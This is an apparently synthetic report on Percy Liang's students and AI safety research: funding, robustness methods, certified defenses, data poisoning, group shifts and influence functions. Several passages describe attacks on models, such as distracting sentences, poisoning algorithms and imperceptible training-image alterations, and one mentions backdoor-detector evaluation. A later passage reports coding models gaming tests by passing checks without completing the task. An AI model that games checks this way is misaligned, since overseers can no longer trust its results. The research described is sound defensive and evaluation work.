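# Percy Liang's influence on AI safety research through his students and collaborators

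## Liang's research group, its safety funding and its way of working

Percy Liang is a computer scientist at Stanford University who works on machine learning and natural language processing. He studied at MIT, finished his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2011, and now directs Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks; the language models behind chatbots are the best-known kind. According to Stanford, Liang currently aims to make these models more accessible through open-source work and more understandable through rigorous benchmarking, and his earlier subjects include robustness and interpretability. Several of the doctoral students he supervised, alone or with another professor, went on to work on AI safety, which studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether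 by failing in ordinary use or by pursuing goals that nobody intended.

### Training, testing and distribution shift

A machine-learning model learns its behavior from training data, such as a large set of X-ray images labeled with the correct diagnoses. Developers adjust the model until its answers fit those examples, then score it on test data it has not seen. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules that many groups use to compare their models. In *Adversarially robust machine learning with guarantees*, Raghunathan (2021) pointed out that benchmark test data closely resemble the training data, though the two are not identical. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how a self-driving car will handle an unexpected construction zone, or how any system will handle an attacker who chooses inputs to fool it.

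A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Ananya Kumar (2023), in *Foundation models for robust machine learning*, gave the examples of tumor detectors in new hospitals, satellite-image models in new countries and wildlife-monitoring models in new forests, all of which lose a great deal of accuracy. Average accuracy can also hide the failure. Koh (2022), in *Reliable machine learning in the wild*, noted that face recognition may do well overall but badly on particular demographic groups. Robustness, a model's ability to keep working under such changes, is the main research subject of six of the eight advisees in the table below.

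### The advisees

Stanford's thesis catalogue lists committee members as well as supervisors as "thesis advisors", but it identifies the actual supervisor in a separate field. Going by that field, Liang was the sole supervisor of Aditi Raghunathan, Pang Wei Koh, Jacob Steinhardt (*Robust learning*, 2018) and Robin Jia (*Building Robust Natural Language Processing Systems*, 2020). He supervised Ananya Kumar jointly with Tengyu Ma. John Hewitt (*Understanding Language Models Through Discovery and by Design*, 2024) had Christopher Manning as primary adviser and Liang as co-adviser. On their websites, Shiori Sagawa names Liang as an adviser, and Rishi Bommasani names Liang and Dan Jurafsky.

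| Advisee | Doctorate | Supervision | Topic | Post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Steinhardt | 2018 | Liang | Learning from data that contain outliers | UC Berkeley faculty; co-founder of the research lab Transluce |
| Robin Jia | 2020 | Liang | Language systems that withstand altered or unfamiliar inputs | Assistant professor, University of Southern California |
| Aditi Raghunathan | 2021 | Liang | Guarantees against deliberately altered inputs | Assistant professor, Carnegie Mellon University |
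| Pang Wei Koh | 2022 | Liang | Tracing errors to training data; distribution shift | Assistant professor, University of Washington |
| Ananya Kumar | 2023 | Liang and Ma | Foundation models under distribution shift | Research lead at Meta, formerly at OpenAI |
| John Hewitt | 2024 | Manning (primary) and Liang | What language models encode, and how to repair them | Assistant professor, Columbia; visiting researcher, Google DeepMind |
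| Shiori Sagawa | Joint papers 2019–2023 | Liang | Distribution shift and weak subgroups | Research scientist, OpenAI |
| Rishi Bommasani | Began 2020 | Liang and Jurafsky | Societal and economic impact of AI | Senior research scholar, Stanford HAI |

Five of the eight became professors with students of their own. The philanthropy Schmidt Sciences lists Koh in *Fellows Community* as a 2024 early-career fellow for work on what it calls "assurance", and it chose Raghunathan under the same heading in 2022. Jia's group at the University of Southern California, the ALLeGRo Lab, has generalization and robustness in its name. Bommasani took a different path. In *Fostering Effective Policy for a Brave New AI World*, an interview by Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, he said his focus had shifted since 2020 from how to build and evaluate AI toward managing its consequences.

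Liang also wrote papers with many people who were not his doctoral students. The one who appears most often in this report is Tatsunori Hashimoto, whom Hewitt remembers as a Stanford postdoc before he became a professor there. Hashimoto wrote several papers on distribution shift with Sagawa, Koh and Liang, and sat on Raghunathan's committee. His later work should not be credited to Liang.

### Who paid for the safety research

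In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, awarded Liang $255,160 for a project called "Predictable AI via Failure Detection and Robustness". The money came from a program funded by Elon Musk and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. *AI Researcher Percy Liang* (Kumar, 2016) reproduces the proposal, which starts from the assumption that training and test conditions are alike. Liang wrote that this assumption often doesn't hold in practice, and that the resulting failures are often silent.

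Liang proposed three lines of work. The first was robustness to a change of context. Ordinary training looks for the model with the lowest expected error on one distribution of data. Liang proposed minimax training, which considers a family of distributions and picks the model whose worst expected error across them is lowest. The second line dealt with models that fit the right outputs for the wrong reasons, and aimed to recover the hidden process behind the data from partial supervision. Third, since either method could rest on a false assumption, Liang wanted tests that run while the system is in use, detect when an assumption fails and trigger a reasonable fallback.

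Two early papers from the grant appeared in 2016. Fereshte Khani and colleagues built a system that turns questions into database queries. It answers only when every mapping consistent with its training data gives the same result, and otherwise abstains. Under their modeling assumptions its answers are always correct, and the guarantee held on a standard set of questions about US geography. Steinhardt and Liang studied how to estimate a model's error rate on new data without correct answers to check against. Both papers fit a view Liang later expressed in an interview with the institute, that average accuracy "is not a good interface for AI safety" because a user can do little with a system that is right 80 percent of the time but cannot indicate when. He argued that if someone asks a system how many painkillers to take and it is unsure, it should say so.

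Revathi Kumar also listed among the grant's activities a June 2016 workshop, "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild", on topics such as adversarial attacks and the use of "red teams" to poison data on purpose. Liang thought a research community was forming around these questions. Six years later, Koh gave his thesis the same title as the workshop.

Open Philanthropy then began funding Liang directly and on a larger scale. It gave him $25,000 in March 2017 to plan a proposal, then $1,337,600 over four years from July 2017 to support him and about three graduate students. It said this and similar grants were meant to build a pipeline of younger researchers, make progress on technical problems, and establish AI safety as a field. Liang planned to spend about 20% of his research time on the agenda. His candidate topics were adversarial attacks, verifying that a machine-learning system does what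 its designers specified, models that can detect the limits of their knowledge, and using natural language to give a system its goals. He thought the general principles from such work were reasonably likely to bear on catastrophic risks from advanced AI, but conceded that this would be much harder for anyone to evaluate than the experiments themselves.

Open Philanthropy, the funder, reported disagreeing with Liang about which problems and approaches mattered most, and attributed this largely to differing intuitions. Its two technical advisers recommended the grant while disagreeing with Liang, and with each other, about parts of the proposal. The program officer, Daniel Dewey, had earlier doubted one line of research until Liang persuaded him that it was likely to be useful. Open Philanthropy left the research directions open and planned detailed check-ins about every six months, so it is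 hard to describe the group's safety work as the funder's design.

Renewal was to depend partly on how well the program had served as a pipeline for students. In 2021 Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $1.5 million over three years, about 50% more per year than before, and repeated the pipeline aim. The renewal suggests that it was satisfied with the first four years, but it published no assessment alongside the renewal to explain why.

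The funder also did not name the students it supported, and several had other funding. Hewitt and Bommasani held fellowships from the National Science Foundation. Sagawa had one from Stanford and one from Apple, according to Princeton University's notice of her talk there, *Distributionally Robust Machine Learning*. Raghunathan is the clearest case of a pipeline in the funder's sense. She held an Open Philanthropy AI fellowship, and Open Philanthropy later helped to fund her own group at Carnegie Mellon, according to *Aditi Raghunathan*, a speaker biography from the machine-learning conference ICLR.

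### Did Liang bring Steinhardt to safety, or the reverse?

Steinhardt was thinking about risks from AI before he came to Stanford. In a 2021 interview on Imbue's podcast, *Jacob Steinhardt, UC Berkeley*, he recalled choosing graduate school in machine learning around 2011 because he reasoned that something smarter than humans would be "a super big deal". He had read that it could be very dangerous and that it could be among the best technologies ever, and he wanted to find out which was right.

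Liang's first research at Stanford had little to do with safety. He studied how a program should reason when searching through every possible answer would take too much computation. Deep learning later mostly removed that problem, and he now considers the topic badly timed. He then tried to work out how to specify formally what software should do, but translating even an ordinary English description into a formal one took enormous effort. So he took a different approach, reasoning that software is dependable when its users know under what conditions it should work, as if under a contract. Machine learning offers a poor contract because the data in use must follow the same distribution as the training data. That condition is very strict, and nobody can check it by looking at a single input, so he began to study distribution shift.

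Steinhardt had a second argument for the same conclusion. Some people worried that human values are too complicated for a machine to learn, and the usual reply was that machines already learn about a complicated world from data. Steinhardt only partly accepted this reply. He argued that a model that has learned what people want in familiar situations may get it wrong in new ones. The model constantly receives new evidence about the world, but it may get little feedback about human values, especially if it is smarter than its supervisors or acts too fast for them.

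He came to study data poisoning, the insertion of harmful examples into training data, through the problem of learning what people want. That requires a lot of data from people, who make mistakes, and while looking for ways to correct their errors he found that the mathematics covered corruption of any kind. In his last two years as a student he worked on data poisoning and on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model err.

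This account barely mentions Liang, and other evidence also suggests that Steinhardt worked independently of him. By June 2015 Steinhardt had written an essay on the short-term and long-term challenges of AI safety. In 2016, while still a student, he wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané, but not Liang. The paper set out five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning, including robustness to distribution shift, and became one of the field's standard references. Even the central idea of Steinhardt's thesis, a condition called resilience under which learning from corrupted data is possible, comes from a paper he wrote with Moses Charikar and Gregory Valiant.

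But Steinhardt listed thirteen papers with Liang on his student website, and about five of them deal with robustness or detecting failure, including work on certified defenses with Koh and Raghunathan. The 2015 proposal and Steinhardt's "contracts" also share a central worry, that a model's assumptions can fail without anyone noticing. It is unclear whether Steinhardt or Liang had this idea first. Steinhardt also consulted part-time for Open Philanthropy during his doctorate, so he may have been a link between the group and its later funder, though the grantmaker did not name the advisers who reviewed Liang's proposal. Most likely, Steinhardt brought the concern with him and the two turned part of it into research together.

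Jia had only done research in computational biology when he decided to study language, and he credits Liang with making the switch possible by taking him on as a rotation student. He does not mention any prior interest in AI risk.

### How the group worked

When Imbue asked Steinhardt about effective research groups, he praised one from graduate school that the interview transcript prints as "Chrissy's group". This is almost certainly "Percy's group", since Liang was Steinhardt's doctoral adviser and the same transcript misspells the roboticist Russ Tedrake's name as "Russ Tedric". Steinhardt singled out the one-to-one meetings rather than anything about the group as a whole. In them, Liang "held us all to very high standards", picked ideas apart and insisted on a clear motivation for each project. Steinhardt said he tries to do the same with his own students but finds it difficult, because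 it takes a lot of attention and can easily discourage people. This is direct testimony that Liang's way of supervising carried over into another lab.

Two theses support this account. Jia wrote that he sometimes rejected one of Liang's suggestions, then realized after days of thought that it had been right. Hewitt talked with his two advisers, Liang and Manning, more or less weekly for six years. He credited Liang with giving him the confidence to write "with more rigor, more precision" and Manning with teaching him to ask who will find an idea useful. He also thanked both for their honest opinions and for the freedom to choose his research and to be unproductive when he needed it. Thesis acknowledgments rarely include complaints, so these are not a balanced appraisal. Still, all three men describe close personal attention to their ideas, and none describes being given a safety agenda.

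Steinhardt's 2018 essay *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* may reflect the same habit. In it, he advises researchers to find out as early as possible whether an idea will fail. He argued that doing the easy parts first, though it feels natural, wastes that work if a hard part proves impossible. He proposed ordering tasks by how fast they are likely to reveal a failure. If a task takes time *t* and succeeds with probability *p*, and failure is equally likely to show up at any moment, the failure rate is ln(1/*p*)/*t*. An easy task of 30 minutes with a 90% chance of success has a rate of about 0.0035 per minute. A hard task of four hours with a 40% chance has a slightly higher rate, about 0.0038, so it should come first. The order flips if failures become visible only at the end of a task, because starting with the easy task then saves 24 minutes on average, compared with 18 for starting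 with the hard one.

Steinhardt wrote that he tries harder and earlier than other people he knows to show that his own ideas cannot work. This resembles the approach in Liang's meetings, but Steinhardt does not credit Liang in the essay. He presents the method as a remedy for more than a year of little progress.

Liang's insistence on reproducible work left clearer traces. He created CodaLab Worksheets, a platform that runs experiments and records the full history of each one, from the raw data to the final result, so that other people can inspect and rerun it. Liang calls his group's papers on the platform "executable papers". Sagawa links to CodaLab for six papers from 2019 to 2022, all written with Liang, including the one that introduced WILDS, a benchmark of real-world distribution shifts. On his own site, Hewitt links to CodaLab for three papers, all with Liang, but not for his papers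 from the same years with Manning and without Liang. Hewitt's papers with Liang from 2022 on offer ordinary code instead, so the practice seems to have been tied more to the group in a particular period than to its individual members.

Liang has since moved from publishing the experiments behind finished papers to doing his research in public. His current project, Marin, is a community that develops foundation models in the open, and he asks anyone who wants to do research with him to start by joining it.

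## Robustness: adversarial inputs, poisoned data and changed conditions

Suppose a classifier is right 99% of the time on a group that makes up 95% of its cases, and 40% of the time on the remaining 5%. Its average accuracy is 0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 40%, or about 96%, but its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where it does worst, is 40%.

Liang and his advisees mostly followed the minimax idea in his 2015 grant proposal. They measured or reduced a model's error under the worst condition in a chosen family, such as all small changes to an image or all mixtures of known groups. The family needs to cover the conditions the model will encounter in use, because a good result means little outside it, but training for conditions that will never occur makes the model less accurate.

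### Distracting sentences

In 2017 computers seemed close to human level on SQuAD, a set of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. The best system's F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, was 84.7 out of 100, compared with 91.2 for people. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, doubted that the systems understood what they read. To test this, they added to each paragraph a sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it.

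One SQuAD question asks which ABC division handles domestic television distribution. Jia and Liang's program changes "ABC" to "NBC" and "domestic" to "foreign", picks a fake answer of the right grammatical type ("Central Park"), and produces a statement that the NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution. Crowdworkers then correct the grammar and remove any sentence that conflicts with the true answer. If several versions remain, the attack uses the one that leads to the model's worst answer.

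The attack lowered the average F1 score of sixteen published models from 75.4 to 36.4. The twelve models that were not used to develop the attack averaged about 38, compared with about 31 for the four that were, but none was robust. For those four, Jia and Liang found that 96.6% of the new errors were answers taken from the added sentence. A less realistic attack, which could add any ten words in any order, lowered the four models' average to below 7.

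The test would prove little if the added sentences also confused people. Human scores fell from 92.6 to 79.5, but the attack uses the worst result from up to five versions of each question, which gives people more chances to make ordinary mistakes. When Jia and Liang instead added one sentence chosen at random, human scores fell by only 3.4 points.

Training on such examples raised one model's score under attack from 34.8 to 70.4, but most of that gain disappeared when Jia and Liang moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and changed the set of fake answers. On this modified attack, the retrained model scored 39.2 and the original scored 34.3. The retrained model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and avoid the usual fake answers.

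Other researchers soon built on the method. *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019) describes a modified version that generates more varied distracting sentences, so that models cannot rely on superficial clues. Jia and Liang later worked with Pranav Rajpurkar on a second version of SQuAD, which includes questions that cannot be answered from the paragraph.

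### Guarantees against altered images

Researchers working on image classifiers had the same problem. Changes to an image that are too small for people to notice can make a classifier fail, and new attacks kept breaking defenses that had withstood every known one. An attack shows only that the worst case is at least as bad as the failure it causes, so a defender needs a proof that the worst case is no worse than some figure. Computing the worst case exactly could take hours for a single image, even on a small network.

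Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, found a limit that a computer can calculate and that training can lower. Let *f*(*x*) be the network's score for a wrong class minus its score for the right one, so that an attack succeeds if it makes *f* positive. The attacker may change each pixel by at most ε, turning the image *x* into *x*′. Then

*f*(*x*′) ≤ *f*(*x*) + ε · max ‖∇*f*‖₁

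where ‖∇*f*‖₁ adds up how steeply *f* changes with each pixel, and the maximum covers every image within the attacker's reach. Some earlier defenses had reduced the steepness only at the original image, which left sharp rises close by for an attacker to find.

That maximum is hard to compute, so Raghunathan and colleagues replaced it with a larger quantity that is easier to compute. In a network with one hidden layer, the steepness depends on the image only through the sensitivity of each hidden unit, a number between 0 and 1. They let these numbers take any values in that range, including combinations that no real image would produce. The resulting problem is still hard, so they loosened it again into a semidefinite program, a kind of optimization over matrices that computers can solve efficiently. Each step can make the limit higher than necessary, but the limit remains valid. If it is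 below zero for every wrong class, no permitted attack on that image can work.

Solving such a program at every step of training would be too slow. But the program has a "dual", a matching minimization problem in which any candidate solution, even a poor one, gives a valid limit. Training can therefore teach the network to classify digits and lower the limit at the same time, and it produces a certificate along with the trained network.

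On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the network misclassified 4.2% of unaltered test images. The certificate guaranteed that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1 could raise the error above 35%. A strong known attack raised it to about 15%, so the worst-case error is between about 15% and 35%.

This is a weak guarantee on an easy task. It covers only networks with a single hidden layer and one narrow kind of attack, which doesn't include rotating a digit. The method also gave no useful guarantee for networks that had not trained against the limit, even when they seemed robust in practice. The same three researchers addressed this last problem in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018), obtaining meaningful guarantees for three networks trained without their method. In 2019 Jia and Raghunathan, with Kerem Göksel and Liang,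 extended such guarantees to language, covering attacks that swap words.

Wong and Kolter, at Carnegie Mellon, independently developed a defense similar to that of Liang's group in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017). They drew a larger, simpler shape around all the outputs that an attacker could cause, and checked whether the predicted class stayed the same throughout it. According to Raghunathan and colleagues, Wong and Kolter's paper appeared shortly after the first version of theirs. On networks of the same design, Wong and Kolter guaranteed an error of at most 26%, compared with 35% for Raghunathan and colleagues, though their network did worse against the actual attack. Their method also worked on deeper networks, one of which had a guaranteed error of at most 5.7%. It seems very likely that certified defenses would have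 developed without Liang's group.

### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning can be as simple as opening an account and posting false reviews. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) assumes that the defender discards outliers and trains on the rest, and that the attacker knows the defense and all the clean data. Its algorithm repeatedly finds the false example that would hurt the current model most, then adjusts the model to reduce the harm. This produces an approximate upper limit on the damage and an actual attack. When the attack does nearly as much damage as the limit allows, there is little room for a worse one.

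The results varied greatly by dataset. Steinhardt and colleagues first assumed an idealized defender who knows the true center of each class. On two image datasets, error in their tests stayed at or below 4% even after the attacker added 30% poisoned data, and the upper bounds on error were 7% and 10%. On film reviews, 3% poisoned data raised the error from 12% to 23%. Text has many irrelevant features, which make it easier for false examples to pass as normal. A real defender has to estimate the class centers from data that may already be poisoned. In that case, 30% poisoned data drove the error on one of the two image datasets to 40%.

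"Certified" also means a weaker guarantee here than it does for altered images. The ceiling holds only if the dataset is large enough for training error to predict test error, and if discarding outliers does little harm to the clean data. Koh, Steinhardt and others later reported in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) that better attacks defeat this type of defense.

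### Groups that the average hides

No attacker is needed for the failure in the opening example, where the model simply does badly on a small group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, worked on this case with Koh and Liang. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, a measure of error, over all examples. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, looks for the parameters θ that achieve

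min over θ of [ max over groups *g* of E(loss of θ on cases from *g*) ]

where E is the expected value. This also protects against any change in the mix of groups, because the loss on a mixture can never exceed the loss on its worst member.

One of their tests used photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds, with waterbirds mostly over water and landbirds mostly over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A model trained in the ordinary way was 97.3% accurate on average but only 60.0% accurate on the group it classified worst. In a second test, where the model had to distinguish blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%.

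Switching to the new objective, group DRO, left accuracy on the worst group in the celebrity test unchanged at 41.1%. Sagawa and colleagues explained that a large neural network can fit its training set perfectly, which brings its training loss close to zero for every group. The network then already satisfies both objectives, so group DRO has nothing left to improve, and the weakness appears only on new images.

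The remedy was strong regularization, which stops a network from fitting its training data too closely. For the celebrity photographs, Sagawa and colleagues made the usual penalty on large parameters a thousand times stronger. The network could no longer fit every example, so it now mattered which errors the objective weighted most. Accuracy on the worst group was 37.8% with ordinary training and 86.7% with group DRO, which lowered average accuracy by about two points. Stopping training early had a similar effect.

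Others had already proposed the group objective. Sagawa and colleagues added an explanation of why it fails in large networks and a stable training algorithm that takes less than 5% longer than the standard one. They also compared group DRO with a simpler remedy, showing the network rare groups more often. On the bird images, the simpler remedy came fairly close, with 88.0% accuracy for the worst group against 91.4% for group DRO. On a language task about whether one sentence contradicts another, it reached only 64.8%, against 77.7% for group DRO.

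The main practical obstacle is that someone has to decide in advance which groups matter and label every training example by group. *Just Train Twice* (2021) aims to improve results for groups on which a model performs poorly, without needing those training labels. ML Anthology lists the paper among Aditi Raghunathan's joint work with Koh, Sagawa and Liang.

### Testing on real shifts

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) worked with specialists in several fields to assemble *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with distribution shifts that occur in practice, unlike the artificial bird photographs. A tumor detector was 93.2% accurate on data from the hospitals in its training set but 70.3% accurate at a new hospital. A toxic-comment detector was 92.2% accurate on average but 56.0% accurate on comments about the demographic group where it did worst.

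Koh and colleagues then tried three specialized training methods, including group DRO. All three helped with toxic comments, where group DRO raised the worst-group figure to 70.0%. On the other nine datasets, the methods hardly helped and sometimes did serious harm. For tumors at the new hospital, they scored from 59.5% to 68.4%, compared with 70.3% for ordinary training, although results varied a lot between runs. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), a paper from Facebook, similarly found that carefully implemented ordinary training matched the best specialized methods across seven datasets.

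This is strong evidence against a hope found in much of the group's work, that the benefits of a better training objective would carry over to new conditions. Group DRO worked when the weak group was known and present in the training data, but it did not make a model work well on data from a new hospital.

Koh and colleagues included only datasets with large performance drops in WILDS, so it does not show how common such failures are. They left out several real shifts that reduced performance only slightly, including one in object recognition for self-driving cars across different locations. *Accuracy on the Line*, a 2021 study that Raghunathan, Sagawa, Koh and Liang wrote with others, reported a strong correlation between models' accuracy on familiar data and on unfamiliar data. If that holds widely, much of the gain in robustness may come from improving accuracy on familiar data.

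### How fine-tuning can do harm

One of the exceptions to that pattern involves adapting existing models. Developers now usually take a model that has already learned useful features from a large dataset and adapt it to their task, instead of training one from scratch. They can fine-tune it, which adjusts every layer, or freeze the features and train only the last layer, which turns features into answers.

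In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022), Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, including Liang, compared fine-tuning with linear probing on ten distribution shifts.

| Method | Average accuracy, familiar data | Average accuracy, shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all layers | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Training the last layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
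| Last layer first, then all layers | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The trouble with fine-tuning comes from the last layer, which usually starts with random values and therefore makes large errors. Training corrects the last layer and the features together. Kumar and colleagues proved that, in a simplified linear network, these corrections change the features only in directions that occur in the training data, and not at all in directions perpendicular to every training example. The features of familiar inputs therefore shift while those of unfamiliar inputs stay largely the same, and the last layer is fitted only to the shifted features.

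Training the last layer first makes its errors small before fine-tuning begins, so fine-tuning hardly changes the features. In one test, the model learned from sketches and then had to recognize photographs, clip art and paintings of the same objects. Fine-tuning alone reached 55.5% accuracy, and training the last layer first reached 80.7%. Other researchers had used this two-step procedure as a rule of thumb. Kumar and colleagues explained why it works and showed that it helps under distribution shift.

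They also measured how far the features moved, using photographs of animals. Fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images about 13% further than those of unfamiliar ones, a modest gap that fits the theory. Training the last layer before full fine-tuning cut the movement roughly twentyfold, which is a more convincing result. The theory assumes good pretrained features and a large shift in the data. When the new images closely resembled the old ones, as in two of the ten tests, full fine-tuning beat training the last layer alone.

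### From image classifiers to language models

On his website, Jia presents the 2017 paper on distracting sentences as an early case for testing robustness, and Cancer-Myth (2026) as his latest work on the same subject. In Cancer-Myth, his group and a team of oncologists tested language models on patients' questions that contain a false presupposition. For example, a patient might ask how to prepare for a treatment that doctors would never use for that cancer. A good answer has to correct the mistake first, and Jia reports that the models fail to challenge it.

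As in the 2017 work, the model has to resist misleading text, but here the question itself contains a false assumption, instead of being a sound question with a distraction placed next to it. This is closer to the unanswerable questions that Jia, Rajpurkar and Liang added to SQuAD in 2018. The danger is also more concrete, since a fluent answer may leave a patient's false belief uncorrected.

Jia's group has also continued to study poisoned data, with a 2025 paper on how to evaluate detectors of backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a particular trigger sets off. Much of its other work is on different topics. In a talk abstract published by the University of Chicago, Jia listed medical evaluation, the internal workings of language models, and audits of copyrighted training data.

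Raghunathan has stayed closer to the original theme. Schmidt Sciences' *When AI Leaves the Lab, What Can We Trust?* describes her recent research as showing how AI systems can become less reliable in use even as their benchmark scores rise. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), for example, Jacob Springer, Raghunathan and others found that too much pretraining makes a model harder to adapt. As in the 2022 paper, a model that looks good before adaptation can turn out worse after it. Liang did not co-write the 2025 paper, and Raghunathan now often publishes with Zico Kolter, whose certified defense once rivaled her own, so Liang is not the only influence on her later work.

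She also built ImpossibleBench (2026) with Ziqian Zhong and Nicholas Carlini to measure how readily language models exploit test cases, for instance by writing code that passes the checks without completing the task. The reading systems of 2017 also used a shortcut to score well, but they learned it from patterns in the training data, whereas a coding model can look for a new one in the test it is given.

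In June 2026 Zhong, Raghunathan and others followed this with a method for repairing benchmarks for AI agents, which Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Measurement Science & Engineering (AIMSEC)* lists as *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*. As the name suggests, a "hacker" looks for ways to cheat and a "fixer" blocks them. Like the attacks on image classifiers that led Raghunathan to certificates in 2018, this approach can reveal weaknesses but cannot prove that none remain.

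## Explaining models through their training data and internal representations

Liang studied why models fail, which a test may not reveal. Jia and Liang's distracting sentences, for example, showed little about what in the training data had made reading systems so easy to mislead. With Koh, Liang traced predictions back to individual training examples, and with Hewitt he studied how researchers can tell what information a model's internal activations carry. Steinhardt later took up the same problem, and in 2024 he co-founded a laboratory that trains AI systems to explain other AI systems.

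### Tracing predictions to training examples

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, wanted to know how a model's prediction would change if one training example had been missing. The direct way to find out is to delete the example and train again, but doing this for every example would take far too long. An influence function estimates the answer without retraining:

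influence of *z* on a test case = −∇*L*(test)ᵀ · *H*⁻¹ · ∇*L*(*z*)

Here *L* is the loss and ∇*L* is its gradient, which measures how the loss changes with each of the model's parameters. The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient for the training example *z* describes how that example pulls on the parameters. *H*, the Hessian, measures how sharply the average training loss curves as the parameters change. Its inverse converts the pull into a change in the parameters, which is larger in directions where the loss curves less. The gradient for the test case then converts that change into a change in the test loss. The result is the influence of *z* per unit of extra weight on it. Deleting one of *n* examples changes its weight by −1/*n*, so multiplying the influence by −1/*n* gives the estimated effect of deletion.

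Suppose the model is a single number θ fitted to nine zeros and one 10, and the loss on a value *x* is (θ − *x*)²/2. The best θ is the mean, which is 1. There, the gradient for the 10 is 1 − 10 = −9 and the Hessian is 1, so the influence of the 10 on θ is 9. The estimated change in θ from deleting the 10 is therefore −9/10, or −0.9. The true change is −1, because the mean of nine zeros is 0. The estimate is 10% too small because it treats the deletion as a tiny change in weight, although the deletion removes a tenth of the data. With 55,000 values instead of ten, it would be about 0.002% too small.

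Koh and Liang call influence functions "a classic technique from robust statistics" and credit work by Cook and others in the 1970s and 1980s, as well as Jaeckel's related 1972 method. *Measuring Stochastic Data Complexity with Boltzmann Influence Functions* (2024) also credits Hampel (1974). These statisticians worked on very small problems, such as one with 24 data points and 10 parameters. For a model with millions of parameters, the Hessian is too large to write out, let alone invert. Koh and Liang used existing methods to approximate the product of the inverse Hessian and the test gradient once per test case, then multiplied the result by each training gradient.

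Koh and Liang checked the estimates against real retraining. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, the two matched closely. For a neural network that had not finished training, so the theory did not strictly apply, the correlation was still 0.86. But that network had only 2,616 parameters, because they had to retrain it many times.

In one of several experiments with these estimates, Koh and Liang deliberately distorted a dataset of about 20,000 diabetic patients, which a model used to predict who would soon return to hospital. Only 3 of the 24 children in the data had returned. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who had not, which left 3 returns among 4 children, and the model then misjudged many children in the test set. The model's coefficients did not reveal the problem, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one marking a patient as a child. The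 influence estimates did reveal it, since the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patients in the model's prediction for one misjudged child. Koh and Liang had planted the fault and knew what to look for, so this was an easier case than a developer would usually face.

Influence also helped find and correct wrong labels. Koh and Liang flipped the labels on 10% of the emails used to train a spam filter. Checking the most influential emails first improved the filter faster than checking emails at random or starting with those that had the highest loss.

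An attacker can use the same mathematics. Koh and Liang demonstrated this on a network that told dogs from fish and classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. They altered training images too slightly for a person to notice, then retrained the network's last layer. Altering one of the 1,800 training images flipped the prediction on a chosen test image in 57% of cases, and altering ten did so for all but one of the 591. Earlier researchers had derived an equivalent attack, but their changes to the images were easy to see. Koh and Liang also studied data poisoning with Steinhardt during the same period.

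### Objections, and the move to large language models

The formula assumes that training has reached a single best setting of the parameters. Deep networks have many equally good settings, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. The Hessian may then have no inverse, so researchers have to modify it before they can use the formula.

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reports fairly accurate influence estimates for shallow networks, including a small one like Koh and Liang's, but frequent errors for very deep and wide ones. On ImageNet, a large photo dataset, the estimates were "highly imprecise". Their quality also depended on details such as the strength of regularization and the choice of test cases. The 0.86 correlation that Koh and Liang reported in 2017 is therefore little evidence that influence estimates are accurate for large models.

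*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) had already raised a separate problem, which is that a small change to a test image can alter its influence scores. This happens because the test gradient changes, even though the rest of the formula stays the same. In the paper's analysis of a simple network, the problem gets worse as the number of input dimensions grows. Someone who wants to hide the source of a bad prediction might be able to exploit this.

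The most important reply, *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), argues that critics had compared influence estimates with the wrong result. In deep networks, the estimates come much closer to the effect of starting from the trained network, changing the weight on one example, and adjusting the parameters with a penalty for large changes to them or to the network's outputs on the training data. They do not predict the effect of deleting the example and retraining from scratch.

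This reply defends the method for a narrower use. A developer can still use it to ask which documents are pushing a finished model toward some behavior. The developer can much less safely conclude that training a new model without those documents would remove the behavior, which is often what a safety team wants to know. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) also examined how researchers validate the estimates rather than the estimates themselves.

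*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023), from Anthropic, then applied the method at a far larger scale, to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The researchers replaced the inverse Hessian with EK-FAC, a structured approximation that takes less compute, and studied how models generalize from their training text. In larger models, the influential passages were related to the output more abstractly, and influence also carried over between languages. But when the researchers reversed the order of key phrases in a training passage, its influence dropped almost to zero. This suggests that some of what looks like general knowledge depends heavily on the order in which the training text states it.

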